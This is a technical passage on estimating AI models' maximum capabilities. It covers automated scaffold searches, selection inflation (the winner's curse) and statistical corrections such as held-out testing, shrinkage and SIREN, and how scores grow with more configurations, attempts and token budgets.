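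In round three, the coding agent compared the two failures. In its written reasoning, it blamed the clean-up instruction, which both scaffolds shared, for making the agent delete things it still needed. It then wrote a scaffold that restored the original prompt and kept two of the fixes. The new scaffold scored only 1.1 points below Terminus-KIRA, and Lee and colleagues take this as support for the diagnosis. But all the scores are multiples of one ninetieth, which suggests 90 runs per scaffold. If so, the three scaffolds had five, six and one fewer successful runs than Terminus-KIRA, and chance alone could easily produce differences of that size.

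The next three rounds also did worse than Terminus-KIRA. In round seven, the coding agent stopped altering the existing parts and added a single command that lists the installed software and available files and puts the list in the prompt before the first model call. This saves the agent being tested a few turns of looking around, and the resulting scaffold was the best of the search. With Opus 4.6, it solved 76.4% of the 89 tasks, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA on the public leaderboard. Lee and colleagues used the same tasks for the search and the final score, so selection inflation may account for some of this lead.

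To find out what the coding agent needs to read, Lee and colleagues repeated a text-classification search but gave the agent less information. When it saw only the earlier code and scores, its best scaffold reached 41.3% on the search tasks. Adding written summaries of the runs gave 38.7%, while the full run records gave 56.7%. They also tested a control that drew new scaffolds independently, without learning from earlier ones. Its best result was 44.2%, higher than GEPA's 40.2% with the same number of candidates. An elaborate search can thus do worse than drawing scaffolds independently if it passes on too little information about earlier runs.

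Meta-Harness could in principle find any scaffold that can be written as a program, but it tries only a few dozen, and most are variations on what the coding agent has already read. The search also depends on the instructions that people write for the coding agent. Lee and colleagues found that improving these instructions helped more than adding rounds or candidates, and they recommend running several short trial searches to refine them. People therefore still do some of the search by hand, but they adjust the coding agent's instructions rather than the scaffold itself.

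Other teams have varied the procedure. *HERO* (2026) used GPT-5 to propose three scaffolds per round until the budget for runs was used up, which took 4 to 11 rounds. It kept the original scaffold if nothing beat it. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write 40 scaffolds for Qwen3 8B. On hard questions, the model scored lower with every one of them than the larger Qwen3 32B did in its original scaffold. It's unclear from the 40 scores whether the small model had reached its maximum or the search had missed a better scaffold.

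### How good AI models are at the search

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) measured how well five leading models improve another agent's scaffold on a fixed budget. Each model worked in two coding scaffolds, its developer's own and a shared one called OpenCode, and ran every search twice. The model inside the agent being improved stayed the same. The searching model could see full results on one set of tasks and only the average score on a second set. It had no access to a third set, which determined the final result. The budget covered four passes through each of the first two sets, so a search could score at most four candidates on the full second set, which had 36 tasks on Terminal-Bench.

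Ursekar and colleagues report gains as a share of the distance between the starting score and 100%. Converted back into ordinary scores, the best average result on each benchmark compares as follows with the best of five ready-made scaffolds around the same model:

| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | After the best search | Best ready-made scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 34% | 76% | 73% |
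| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection) | 46% | 72% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 24% | 46% | 61% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 0% | 49% | 51% |

Claude Opus 5 produced the best result on the first three benchmarks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on GAIA, where the starting scaffold didn't work at all. The weakest searcher, GPT-5.6 Terra, made no clear improvement on BrowseComp-Plus or Terminal-Bench.

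On three of the benchmarks, the best search and the best ready-made scaffold scored too close together to tell which was better. On Terminal-Bench, the best search nearly doubled the starting score, from 24% to 46%, but still ended about 15 points below a publicly available ready-made scaffold. The rules required candidates to be written in Python but let the searching model rewrite nearly everything else. If those rules allowed an equivalent of the ready-made scaffold, the search fell at least about 15 points short of the best score it could have reached. An evaluator who saw only the rise in score might well have concluded that the search was thorough.

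The outcome also depends on luck in the search. Kimi K3 searched twice on OfficeQA in the shared coding scaffold, with the same starting point and budget. One search ended at about 49% and the other at about 73%, so an evaluator who had run only the first would have reported a score about 24 points lower than the same method could reach.

Searches that tried changing more parts of the scaffold tended to produce larger gains. Ursekar and colleagues listed eight things a search could alter, including the prompt, the step limit, the tool descriptions and the way the agent extracts its answer. The share of these that a search tried changing correlated with its gain on all four benchmarks, with rank correlations from 0.34 to 0.88. Broad searches also made more changes, so breadth may matter less than effort. Many searches submitted changes to only a few parts. On OfficeQA, 19 of 20 submissions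 changed the prompt, but only 7 changed which tools the agent had.

Searches in which the model spent more of its actions reading evaluation results gained less, with correlations from −0.31 to −0.64. This does not necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that full run records made the search far better, because models that were already struggling may have read more for that reason. The correlations also don't measure the effect of access to detailed records, since every searching model had it. Models requested those records in only 7 of 111 searches, 16 times in all, perhaps because the scores for individual tasks were enough to locate the failures. Lee and colleagues tested access directly by removing the records, so their experiment is better evidence on whether it helps, although it covers only text classification.

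Changing the model that ran the search changed the gain by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.08 for changing the coding scaffold it worked in. Across five successive GPT releases used to run the search, the gain on OfficeQA rose from 0.03 to 0.49 with the same starting scaffold and budget. An automated search that used an earlier release could therefore have fallen far short of the evaluated model's maximum, and a later release would have come closer to that same model's maximum.

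## Why the best of many measured scores is too high, and how to correct it

Selection inflation is the gap Ŝ(w) − S(w) between the winner's measured and true scores. Economists call it the winner's curse, because the bidder who wins an auction is often the one who overestimated the prize the most. Smith and Winkler (2006) described the same effect in decision analysis as the optimizer's curse. The size of the gap depends on how many configurations the evaluator tries, how noisy the scores are and how much the configurations' true scores differ.

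### How large the excess is

Suppose an evaluator tries K configurations that all have the same true score S. Each measured score is S plus an error. The errors are roughly normal with standard error e, and they are independent, as they would be if every configuration ran on its own random sample of tasks. The winner is then simply the configuration with the largest error, and its expected score is

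E[Ŝ(w)] = S + e·κ(K)

where κ(K) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one configuration, 1.03 for 4 and 1.77 for 16. Because the configurations are equally good, the whole of e·κ(K) is inflation.

When the score is the share of n tasks solved, e is √(S(1 − S)/n). For a true success rate of 50% on 100 tasks, e is 5 percentage points. If the evaluator tries 20 configurations that all have this true rate, κ is 1.87 and the winner's expected score is 50 + 5 × 1.87, or about 59%. The apparent gain of 9 points comes entirely from measurement error.

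| Configurations tried | κ | Inflation on 100 tasks | Inflation on 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 5.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 6.3 |

The inflation grows more slowly as the number of configurations rises, so most of it comes from the first few. The inflation shrinks slowly as the number of tasks n rises, because e is inversely proportional to the square root of n. With 20 configurations, an evaluator would need about 8,700 tasks to reduce the inflation to 1 point by enlarging the benchmark alone.

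### Shared errors and real differences

Evaluators usually run every configuration on the same tasks, so part of the error is shared. An unusually hard batch of tasks lowers all the scores together and doesn't affect which configuration wins. Only the part of the error specific to each configuration can change the winner. If u is the standard error of that part, the expected inflation is u·κ(K) instead of e·κ(K). If a quarter of the error variance is shared, u is 4.3 points in the example and the winner's expected score drops from 59.3% to 58.1%. The shared part can still make any one report too high or too low, but it averages out to zero.

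*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang et al.) simulated a search over equally good configurations, all run on the same 500 tasks, which varied in difficulty. The best score was too high by an average of 1.5 points with 3 configurations, 3.1 with 10 and 4.0 with 50. If the configurations' errors had been independent, the predicted excess would have been 1.9, 3.4 and 4.9 points. Differences in task difficulty account for about 23% of the variance in this simulation, and removing that share lowers the predictions to 1.6, 3.0 and 4.3 points, close to the simulated results.

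Real differences between configurations also reduce the inflation. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model them by letting the true scores vary around their average with standard deviation s. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + u²), and the winner's expected lead over the average is κ(K) times that. Only part of this lead is real. The real share is

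h² = s² / (s² + u²)

and the remaining 1 − h² is inflation. Animal breeders use the same relation to predict how much of the best animals' measured advantage their offspring will inherit.

Suppose 20 configurations average 50%, and s and u are both 5 points. The winner's measured score will average about 63.2% and its true score about 56.6%, so the inflation is 6.6 points, down from 9.3 when all the configurations had the same true score. If s were 10 points, the inflation would be 4.2.

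Noise also leads the evaluator to choose worse configurations. In the same example, the best of the 20 configurations has an expected true score of 59.3%, but the one with the highest measured score has an expected true score of only 56.6%. This adds 2.7 points to the search shortfall. A held-out test of the winner would remove the 6.6 points of inflation, but recovering the 2.7 points would require better measurement during the search.

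### Why significance tests are not enough

An evaluator who accepts a new configuration only if its gain is statistically significant can still be misled by luck when testing many configurations. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a gain where there is none. Across 20 independent tests of configurations with no real gain, the chance of at least one false gain is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 configurations would then have to pass at the 0.25% level, which brings the overall chance of a false gain back to about 5%.

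Comparisons of several configurations with the same baseline aren't independent. If the baseline scored low by chance, many configurations will look like improvements at once. This makes the chance of at least one false gain somewhat lower than 64%, but on average one in 20 comparisons will still show a false gain.

A stricter test makes false gains rarer, but it doesn't correct the size of the gains that pass, which are inflated because a configuration had to score well to pass. Hu and Tang work out a simple case in which a change makes the agent worse by one standard error of the comparison and the evaluator accepts any measured gain. The evaluator accepts the change 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. If the standard error is 5 points, an accepted change that lowers the true score by 5 points appears, on average, to raise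 it by about 2.6.

Putting an ordinary confidence interval around the winner's score doesn't help either. In another of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, with 50 equally good configurations, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 49% of the time. Every time it missed, the interval lay above the true score, because it was wide enough but centred too high.

Selection inflation can distort comparisons as well as single scores. Zhang and colleagues simulated two systems of identical quality, one with 3 configurations and the other with 50. The system with 50 had the higher best score in 94% of trials. An evaluator who tries more scaffolds for one model than for another could therefore rank the two models wrongly, even if none of the extra scaffolds is actually better.

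### What happens when a search reuses its tasks

The formulas describe one round of selection on fresh tasks, but most searches run for many rounds on the same tasks. Hu and Tang studied this with small Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model is given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. The tasks were sorting questions by type of answer (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang estimated the true scores on another 600 items that the loop never used.

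In a preliminary set of runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the 600 items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace. With 16 selection items, the top-scoring candidate's real lead over the others in its round was 1 to 51% of its measured lead. The formula for h² predicted this share to within about 6 percentage points on average across nine settings and a range of selection-set sizes. It predicted too large a share where a few rewrites were extremely bad, because such effects don't follow a normal distribution.

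Hu and Tang then wrote down five hypotheses and ran 288 loops of up to 20 rounds to test them. The clearest result was that the loops' final scores on their selection items were less inflated when there were more of those items. When the selection set had 16 items, these scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600 held-out items. A set of 256 cut the excess to between 1 and 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four combinations of model and task, and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, on Banking77.

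The inflation grew over the rounds. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 after the tenth. But each later acceptance added only 5.2 points, while the formula for fresh tasks predicts 9.7. Hu and Tang suggest this is because an instruction that won by luck has a high score on the reused items, so a challenger has to be very good or very lucky to replace it. They call this lock-in. The pattern fits their explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

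The other hypotheses did less well. Hu and Tang expected a larger selection set to lead to better instructions, and on TREC it did. The average held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K the gain did not clearly rise, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points. They also expected loops with 16 items to lower accuracy on Banking77, as the preliminary runs had. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, which is within the noise, while the loops' own scores rose by 12.5. The last two hypotheses were that more careful rules for accepting a change would beat accepting any change that raised the measured score, but neither rule did.

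### The same error in GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also measured the inflation in two widely used prompt optimizers: GEPA, which rewrites prompts after reading failed attempts, and MIPROv2, which picks from instructions written in advance. Both improved prompts for Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a one-sentence instruction. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over five searches.

| Optimizer and task | Selection items | Gain on selection items | Gain on held-out items |
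|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

When GEPA scored prompts on 16 items, its scores overstated the gain on TREC by more than 26 points, yet the prompts it found were about as good as those it found with 256 items. Both searches had the same limit on evaluations. Scoring a prompt on 16 items takes a sixteenth as many evaluations, so the search with the smaller set could build a pool of 91 prompts, compared with 9 with the larger set. The extra search seems to have made up for the less accurate scores. MIPROv2 tried the same number of combinations whatever the size of the set, and the larger set nearly doubled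 its real gain on TREC but required sixteen times as many evaluations.

A smaller share of the measured gain was real when the search started from a good prompt. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompts with 16 selection items, the measured gains were 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Evaluators who start from a strong public scaffold are in a similar position, because there is little left to gain and the scores are as noisy as before.

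GEPA's developers measured their published gains on separate test sets, so these results don't cast doubt on those gains. The results cover only short tasks with small models, and Hu and Tang didn't test any agents. An agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next, which adds noise specific to each configuration. If the true differences between configurations are the same size, the formulas predict more inflation for agents than Hu and Tang found.

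### Leaderboards

A public leaderboard also selects the best of many scores, although different teams do the searching. Xu and colleagues estimated how much this inflates the top score, using each entry's result on each task. An entry may be a model together with its scaffold. Their data covered 173 entries and 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified. They drew 268 tasks at random with replacement, ranked all the entries on this sample, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full 500. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the excess, and multiplied it by √(268/500), because a smaller sample is noisier than the full benchmark. Drawing 500 tasks each time would be less reliable, because the usual justification for resampling fails when entries are nearly tied.

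Two entries shared first place with 79.2%. The estimated inflation was 0.9 points, so their corrected score is 78.3%. If all 173 entries had been equally good, with independent errors, the formula would have given nearly 5 points. The estimate is much lower because most entries are clearly worse than the leaders and the strong ones tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

An inflation of 0.9 points is still large compared with the margins by which records are broken. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. In the resampled rankings, each of the two leaders came first about 30% of the time, and the third entry came first 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues count 13 top entries that the benchmark can't put in order. The inflation is larger on benchmarks with few tasks. On the airline part of τ²-bench, which has 50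 tasks, the leader's score needed a correction of 3.1 points even though only seven models had competed.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by picking the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. The error in the winner's score averaged 2.4 points over 14 benchmarks before the correction and 0.7 after.

The correction accounts only for selection among published entries. A team may have tried 50 scaffolds on the same tasks and submitted the best, and the leaderboard has no record of the other 49. A top score could therefore be inflated by well over 0.9 points. An evaluator who kept the results of every configuration on every task could apply the method to a private search. However, the method assumes a fixed list of candidates, which is not the case when a program writes new scaffolds based on earlier scores.

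### Scoring the winner on fresh tasks

The most dependable correction is still to score the winner on held-out tasks, which gives an estimate that is right on average however complicated the search was. To report a gain, the evaluator also has to score the starting configuration on the same tasks.

If a program writes new candidates after reading failures, the evaluator should keep three sets of tasks separate. The feedback set supplies the failures, the selection set decides which candidate to keep, and the held-out set gives the final score. Without a separate feedback set, the program can write a candidate to fit the tasks used for selection, which adds to the inflation from luck. Hu and Tang used 256 items for feedback, 16 to 256 for selection and 600 for the final score. *HarnessOpt-Bench* divided its agent tasks similarly, but its selection set had only 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, so the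 standard error of a score near 50% was about 8 points. Choosing among just four equally good scaffolds would have inflated the winner's score on that set by up to 8 or 9 points.

The right size for the held-out set depends on the claim. Suppose the winner solves 60% of 100 held-out tasks. The standard error is 4.9 points, and the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true score is at least 52%. With 400 tasks, the bound rises to 56%. Running each held-out task several times reduces the error from luck in individual runs, but not the error from which tasks the set happens to contain.

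Hu and Tang tested small held-out sets on 151 loops that had used 16 selection items. The loops' own scores overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. Scoring the starting instruction and a late one on 16 fresh items removed the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points. The error fell to 5.7 points with 64 items and 4.4 with 128. The 64-item check took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search had used. But the average true gain was only 6.2 points, so an error of 5.7 could make a gain of that size look close to zero or nearly double. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points takes a few hundred held-out items.

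Agent benchmarks often have too few tasks to split this way. In the earlier example with 20 configurations and 100 tasks, an evaluator who set aside half the tasks would choose the winner on the other 50. The winner's expected true score would fall from 56.6% to 55.4% because the choice would be less reliable, and the held-out score would have a standard error of 7 points. The held-out score is still a better basis for a lower bound on the model's maximum than a score inflated by an unknown amount.

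A held-out set stays held out only as long as nobody uses it to choose anything. If the evaluator sees a disappointing final score, changes the scaffold and tests again on the same tasks, the evaluator is now using those tasks for selection. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) studies how to limit the overfitting that such reuse causes.

The search and held-out sets also have to differ in content. After their study, Hu and Tang found that 12 TREC questions in the held-out set also appeared word for word among the items available for the search. Leaving them out changed none of the main results. A shortcut that works throughout a benchmark, such as an answer file left in every task folder, will also raise the held-out score.

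### Stricter acceptance rules

Evaluators can also try to keep lucky candidates from winning in the first place. In select-then-confirm, the search picks the best candidate on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current configuration on the other half. Another rule, which Hu and Tang call a Bayes gate, uses a pilot run to estimate how good the typical candidate is. If the errors are independent and candidates change the true score by μ on average, with standard deviation s, the best rule for a single decision is to accept only a measured gain above

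−μ · e² / s²

where e is now the standard error of the comparison. Suppose the average change costs 5 points and both s and e are 5. The threshold is then 5 points. If e is 10, it rises to 20. When most changes do harm and the measurements are poor, a small measured gain is more likely to be luck than improvement.

Select-then-confirm and the Bayes gate helped for single decisions on 16 fresh items. The simple rule of accepting any measured gain lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while select-then-confirm raised it by 0.06 and the Bayes gate by 0.28, mainly because they accepted fewer changes. The advantage disappeared over complete searches that reused the same 16 items. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below the simple rule and the Bayes gate 2.1 points below, though both differences could be chance. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level did much worse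 on TREC, ending 7.4 points below the simple rule for the smaller model and 12.3 points below for the larger, because with so few items it rejected nearly every change. Lock-in may explain why the more cautious rules didn't help in complete searches, since the reused scores already make the simple rule harder to satisfy as the search goes on.

Select-then-confirm didn't make the loops' own scores trustworthy either. With 16 items, the final score was still 10 to 18 points higher than held-out accuracy. An accepted candidate has passed two tests, but luck on both halves of the selection set helped it pass, and the next round reuses both halves.

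### Shrinking the winner's lead

Shrinkage corrects the reported score without further runs. The evaluator estimates h² from the existing results and keeps only that share of the winner's lead over the average. If the winner's measured score was 63.2%, the average was 50% and h² is 0.5, the corrected score is 56.6%.

Hu and Tang estimated h² from how much the candidates' answers differed item by item. For single rounds with 16 items, this brought the winners' average lead to within 0.6 points of the held-out value, instead of 5.0 points away. Over complete searches, it cut the average bias in the reported gain from 10.8 points to 0.7. A single report was still typically off by 10.7 points, no better than testing on 16 fresh items.

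The method fails when the candidates share an error, because shrinkage adjusts only the winner's lead over the other candidates. If the whole group's scores are too high, the correction does not remove that excess. In Hu and Tang's loops, this happened as luck accumulated in the current instruction, and errors in the corrected gains ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points depending on the model and task. Estimates of h² from a single search are also rough, especially with few candidates.

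### SIREN

A single split into selection and held-out tasks wastes data, and its result depends on which tasks fall on which side. Zhang and colleagues' method, SIREN, splits the tasks repeatedly instead. After the search has finished, the evaluator fixes a shortlist of the candidates found and collects a pool of tasks that the search didn't use. SIREN splits this pool randomly into two halves, scores every candidate on the first half, and gives better-scoring candidates more weight. It then uses those weights to average the candidates' scores on the second half. In the main experiments, SIREN averaged the results of ten random splits.

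Weighting the candidates avoids a problem with picking one winner per split. When two candidates are nearly tied, the winner can change from split to split, and the usual uncertainty calculation misses this. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals for the pick-one rule contained the right value as little as 90% of the time, while intervals for the weighted rule contained it 94 to 96% of the time. SIREN gets these intervals by recalculating the result thousands of times with random weights on the tasks in the pool. This accounts for each task's effect on both the choice of candidate and the final score, and doesn't require another search.

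Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. They ran two kinds of prompt search for eleven open-weight models at four budgets. The naive best score, which is the highest score on the pool, exceeded the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the kind of search. SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of the reference value. The difference could change decisions. In the 44 cases that used random search on the law questions, the naive score was right about whether tuning had beaten the untuned prompt 15 times, and SIREN was right 42 times.

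Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the 1.0 to 3.1 points do not measure inflation alone. Part of the gap comes from comparing two different rules, since the reference value is the score of SIREN's weighted rule and the naive score is that of a single winner. That part is probably large, because in the main experiments a candidate that scored 40% got only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scored 30%. The reference value was therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, and the best candidate would score above that average even without luck.

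The naive score was only 0.22 points too high when measured against the expected result of its own rule, and both it and SIREN gave the correct answer about tuning in 165 of 176 cases. But this comparison treats the observed scores as the whole population of tasks, so it counts any luck in them as real ability and probably understates the inflation. The simulation with equally good configurations is better evidence, because the true score is known and is the same under either rule. In that simulation, the naive score was 1.5 to 4.0 points too high, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points.

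Near-equal weights are a drawback when estimating a model's maximum because they mix weaker candidates into the result. An evaluator can give the best candidates more weight, as Zhang and colleagues did in their simulations, or score only the winner on held-out tasks.

SIREN takes the shortlist from one completed search as given, so its intervals don't account for chance variation in the search itself. That variation can be large, as Kimi K3's two unequal searches on OfficeQA showed, and measuring it requires repeating the search. Zhang and colleagues ran 20 complete searches for one model on the law questions. The resulting prompts averaged 32.4% on tasks the searches hadn't used, close to SIREN's average estimate of 32.7%.

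## How the best score grows with effort, and how to tell that it has levelled off

A held-out test shows how good the winning configuration is, but not whether a longer search would have found a better one. To judge that, evaluators plot the best score against effort and look for the point where it stops rising. Effort can mean the number of configurations tried, the work put into building each one, or the tokens and attempts the agent gets for each task. Trying more configurations or building them better reduces the search shortfall without changing the ceiling. A larger token budget can raise the ceiling itself, because the ceiling is always defined for a stated budget.

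### Trying more configurations

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, found a way to draw the first of these curves from trials that an evaluator has already run. They applied it to language classifiers trained with randomly chosen settings, but it works for any random search. Let V be the score of a configuration drawn at random. The best of n draws is at most v only if all n scores are, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that the best is below v leaves the probability that it is exactly v. The expected best score is therefore

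E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the observed scores. The evaluator estimates each probability from the share of those scores that are at most v or strictly less than v, whichever the probability refers to.

Suppose five configurations scored 40, 44, 50, 52 and 64. Four of the five scored below 64, so the chance that the best of two draws is 64 is 1 − (4/5)², or 36%. The chances for the other scores, from 52 down to 40, are 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%, which makes the expected best of two draws 54.5.

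For five draws, the formula gives 59.8, although the best of these five configurations scored 64, because it allows the same configuration to be drawn more than once. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this makes the estimate too low on average. Their unbiased version averages the best score over every possible group of n different configurations.

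| Configurations tried | Expected best, with repeats | Expected best, without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| 3 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| 4 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| 5 | 59.8 | 64.0 |

Each further randomly drawn configuration adds less, on average, than the one before. After n configurations, the next one raises the best score above some level x only if all n earlier scores were at or below x and the new one is above it. If F(x) is the chance that a single score is at or below x, this has probability F(x)ⁿ(1 − F(x)), which shrinks as n grows. Ignoring ties, the tenth configuration has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance.

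Neither column can go above 64, the best score in the sample. If one configuration in 50 would score 80, five random draws would miss it 90% of the time, and the curve would look the same. Dodge and colleagues therefore make no claims about what happens beyond the number of trials run. Ordinary error bars don't reveal the problem either. Evaluators often calculate them by resampling the observed scores, which never produces a score above the observed best. In simulations with 50 scores, Tang and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true expected best score from 20 trials only about 70% of the time.

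The curve is more useful for comparisons within the range of effort that the evaluator has tried. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials for each of two text classifiers. The simpler one had the higher expected best score with fewer than 10 trials, but the neural network overtook it with more. For the same reason, an evaluator who tries only a few scaffolds on each of two models could rank them wrongly.

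The formula assumes that the order of the trials doesn't matter, which isn't true of a search in which earlier results guide later trials. The Meta-Harness search on TerminalBench-2 went six rounds without beating its starting scaffold and found its best one in the seventh. To draw a curve for such a search, an evaluator would have to repeat the whole search several times and average the best score reached by each round.

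### Putting more work into each scaffold

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the effort spent writing each scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, at four settings of reasoning effort, which control how much Opus deliberates as it works. The tasks were 3,900 questions from four benchmarks about what people in a story believe and want. Opus could see the answers to a 5% sample, run its scaffold on that sample and revise the scaffold any number of times. It built six scaffolds at each setting, three in each of two coding environments.

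| Reasoning effort of the builder | Average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 48.8% | |
| Low | 71.1% | 22.3 points |
| Medium | 79.3% | 8.2 |
| High | 80.7% | 1.4 |
| Extra-high | 85.6% | 4.9 |

Going from high to extra-high effort added 4.9 points, a statistically significant increase, but an evaluator who had stopped at high effort, after a gain of 1.4 points, might well have concluded that accuracy had levelled off. With only six scaffolds per setting, the gain of 1.4 points has a standard error of about 3, so the slowdown at high effort may be chance. Extra-high effort still didn't reach the model's maximum, because a scaffold that people had designed for such questions brought the same model to 93.9%.

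Trying more configurations would not easily have made up for putting little effort into each. The accuracy of the low-effort scaffolds had a standard deviation of 3.1 points. If further ones varied as much, the best of 20 would have an expected accuracy of about 77%, still below the average scaffold built at medium effort. More rounds of testing didn't clearly help either. Across the scaffolds built by all of Qian and colleagues' builder models, the number of test rounds had a correlation of only 0.17 with final accuracy. But the builders were told to test sparingly and used between 2 and 15 rounds, so the result doesn't rule out gains from a much longer search.

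With more effort, Opus wrote longer programs that did more of the reasoning in code. Among the scaffolds that recorded how they reached each answer, the share of questions answered by code without calling GPT-5.4-mini correlated with accuracy at 0.72. One of the scaffolds written at extra-high effort answered every question this way. The highest scores on this curve may therefore reflect the scaffolds' abilities more than GPT-5.4-mini's.

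### Allowing more attempts

The expected-maximum calculation also covers repeated attempts at a single task. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the best of k attempts scores 1 whenever any of them succeeds, so its expected value is pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by making n attempts, where n is at least k, and counting the c successes:

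pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n all failed. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give 67%. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average because it can count the same attempt twice, as in the table's column with repeats. The evaluator calculates pass@k for each task, then averages the results.

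Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. The gain depends on being able to recognise a correct answer. A further-trained version solved 37.7% with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the problems' own tests to choose the best answer, and 44.5% when they used the model's own probabilities. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) points out that few studies count the computation used to choose or check answers in the same budget as the computation used to write them, so extra attempts appear to need less computation than they do.

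The best settings also change with the number of attempts. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature (which controls how random the output is) was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A configuration chosen for its single-attempt score (pass@1) may therefore understate what the model can do with many attempts.

If all n attempts at a task fail, the estimate is 0 for every k up to n, but the true success rate may be above 0. After 200 failures in a row, a rate of 1.5% is still plausible, and at that rate 100 attempts would include at least one success 78% of the time.

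### Allowing more tokens

AISI has run the most detailed studies of token budgets, starting with computer security. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, agents had up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a task. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took twice as many tokens as the last. Older models gained less from the larger budgets. Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average.

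AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect of a larger token budget as a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the model succeeds at tasks of that length 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon on narrow cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Newer models gained more, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Testing only at a small fixed budget would therefore understate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

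The estimate of 14 hours is much less certain than the rise. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of those six on every attempt under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt without the cap. The 14-hour horizon is therefore an extrapolation beyond the longest task. AISI kept the small cap for its long-term trend partly because success rates without it were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The cap also keeps results comparable over time, but those results understate what the models can do.

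*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five more benchmarks to see whether other fields show the same growth. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in five of those runs it learned whether its submitted answers were correct. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. When a run outgrew the model's context window, the scaffold replaced the earlier steps with a summary. The table compares scores at the budget that published evaluations usually allow with scores at the largest budget tested. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

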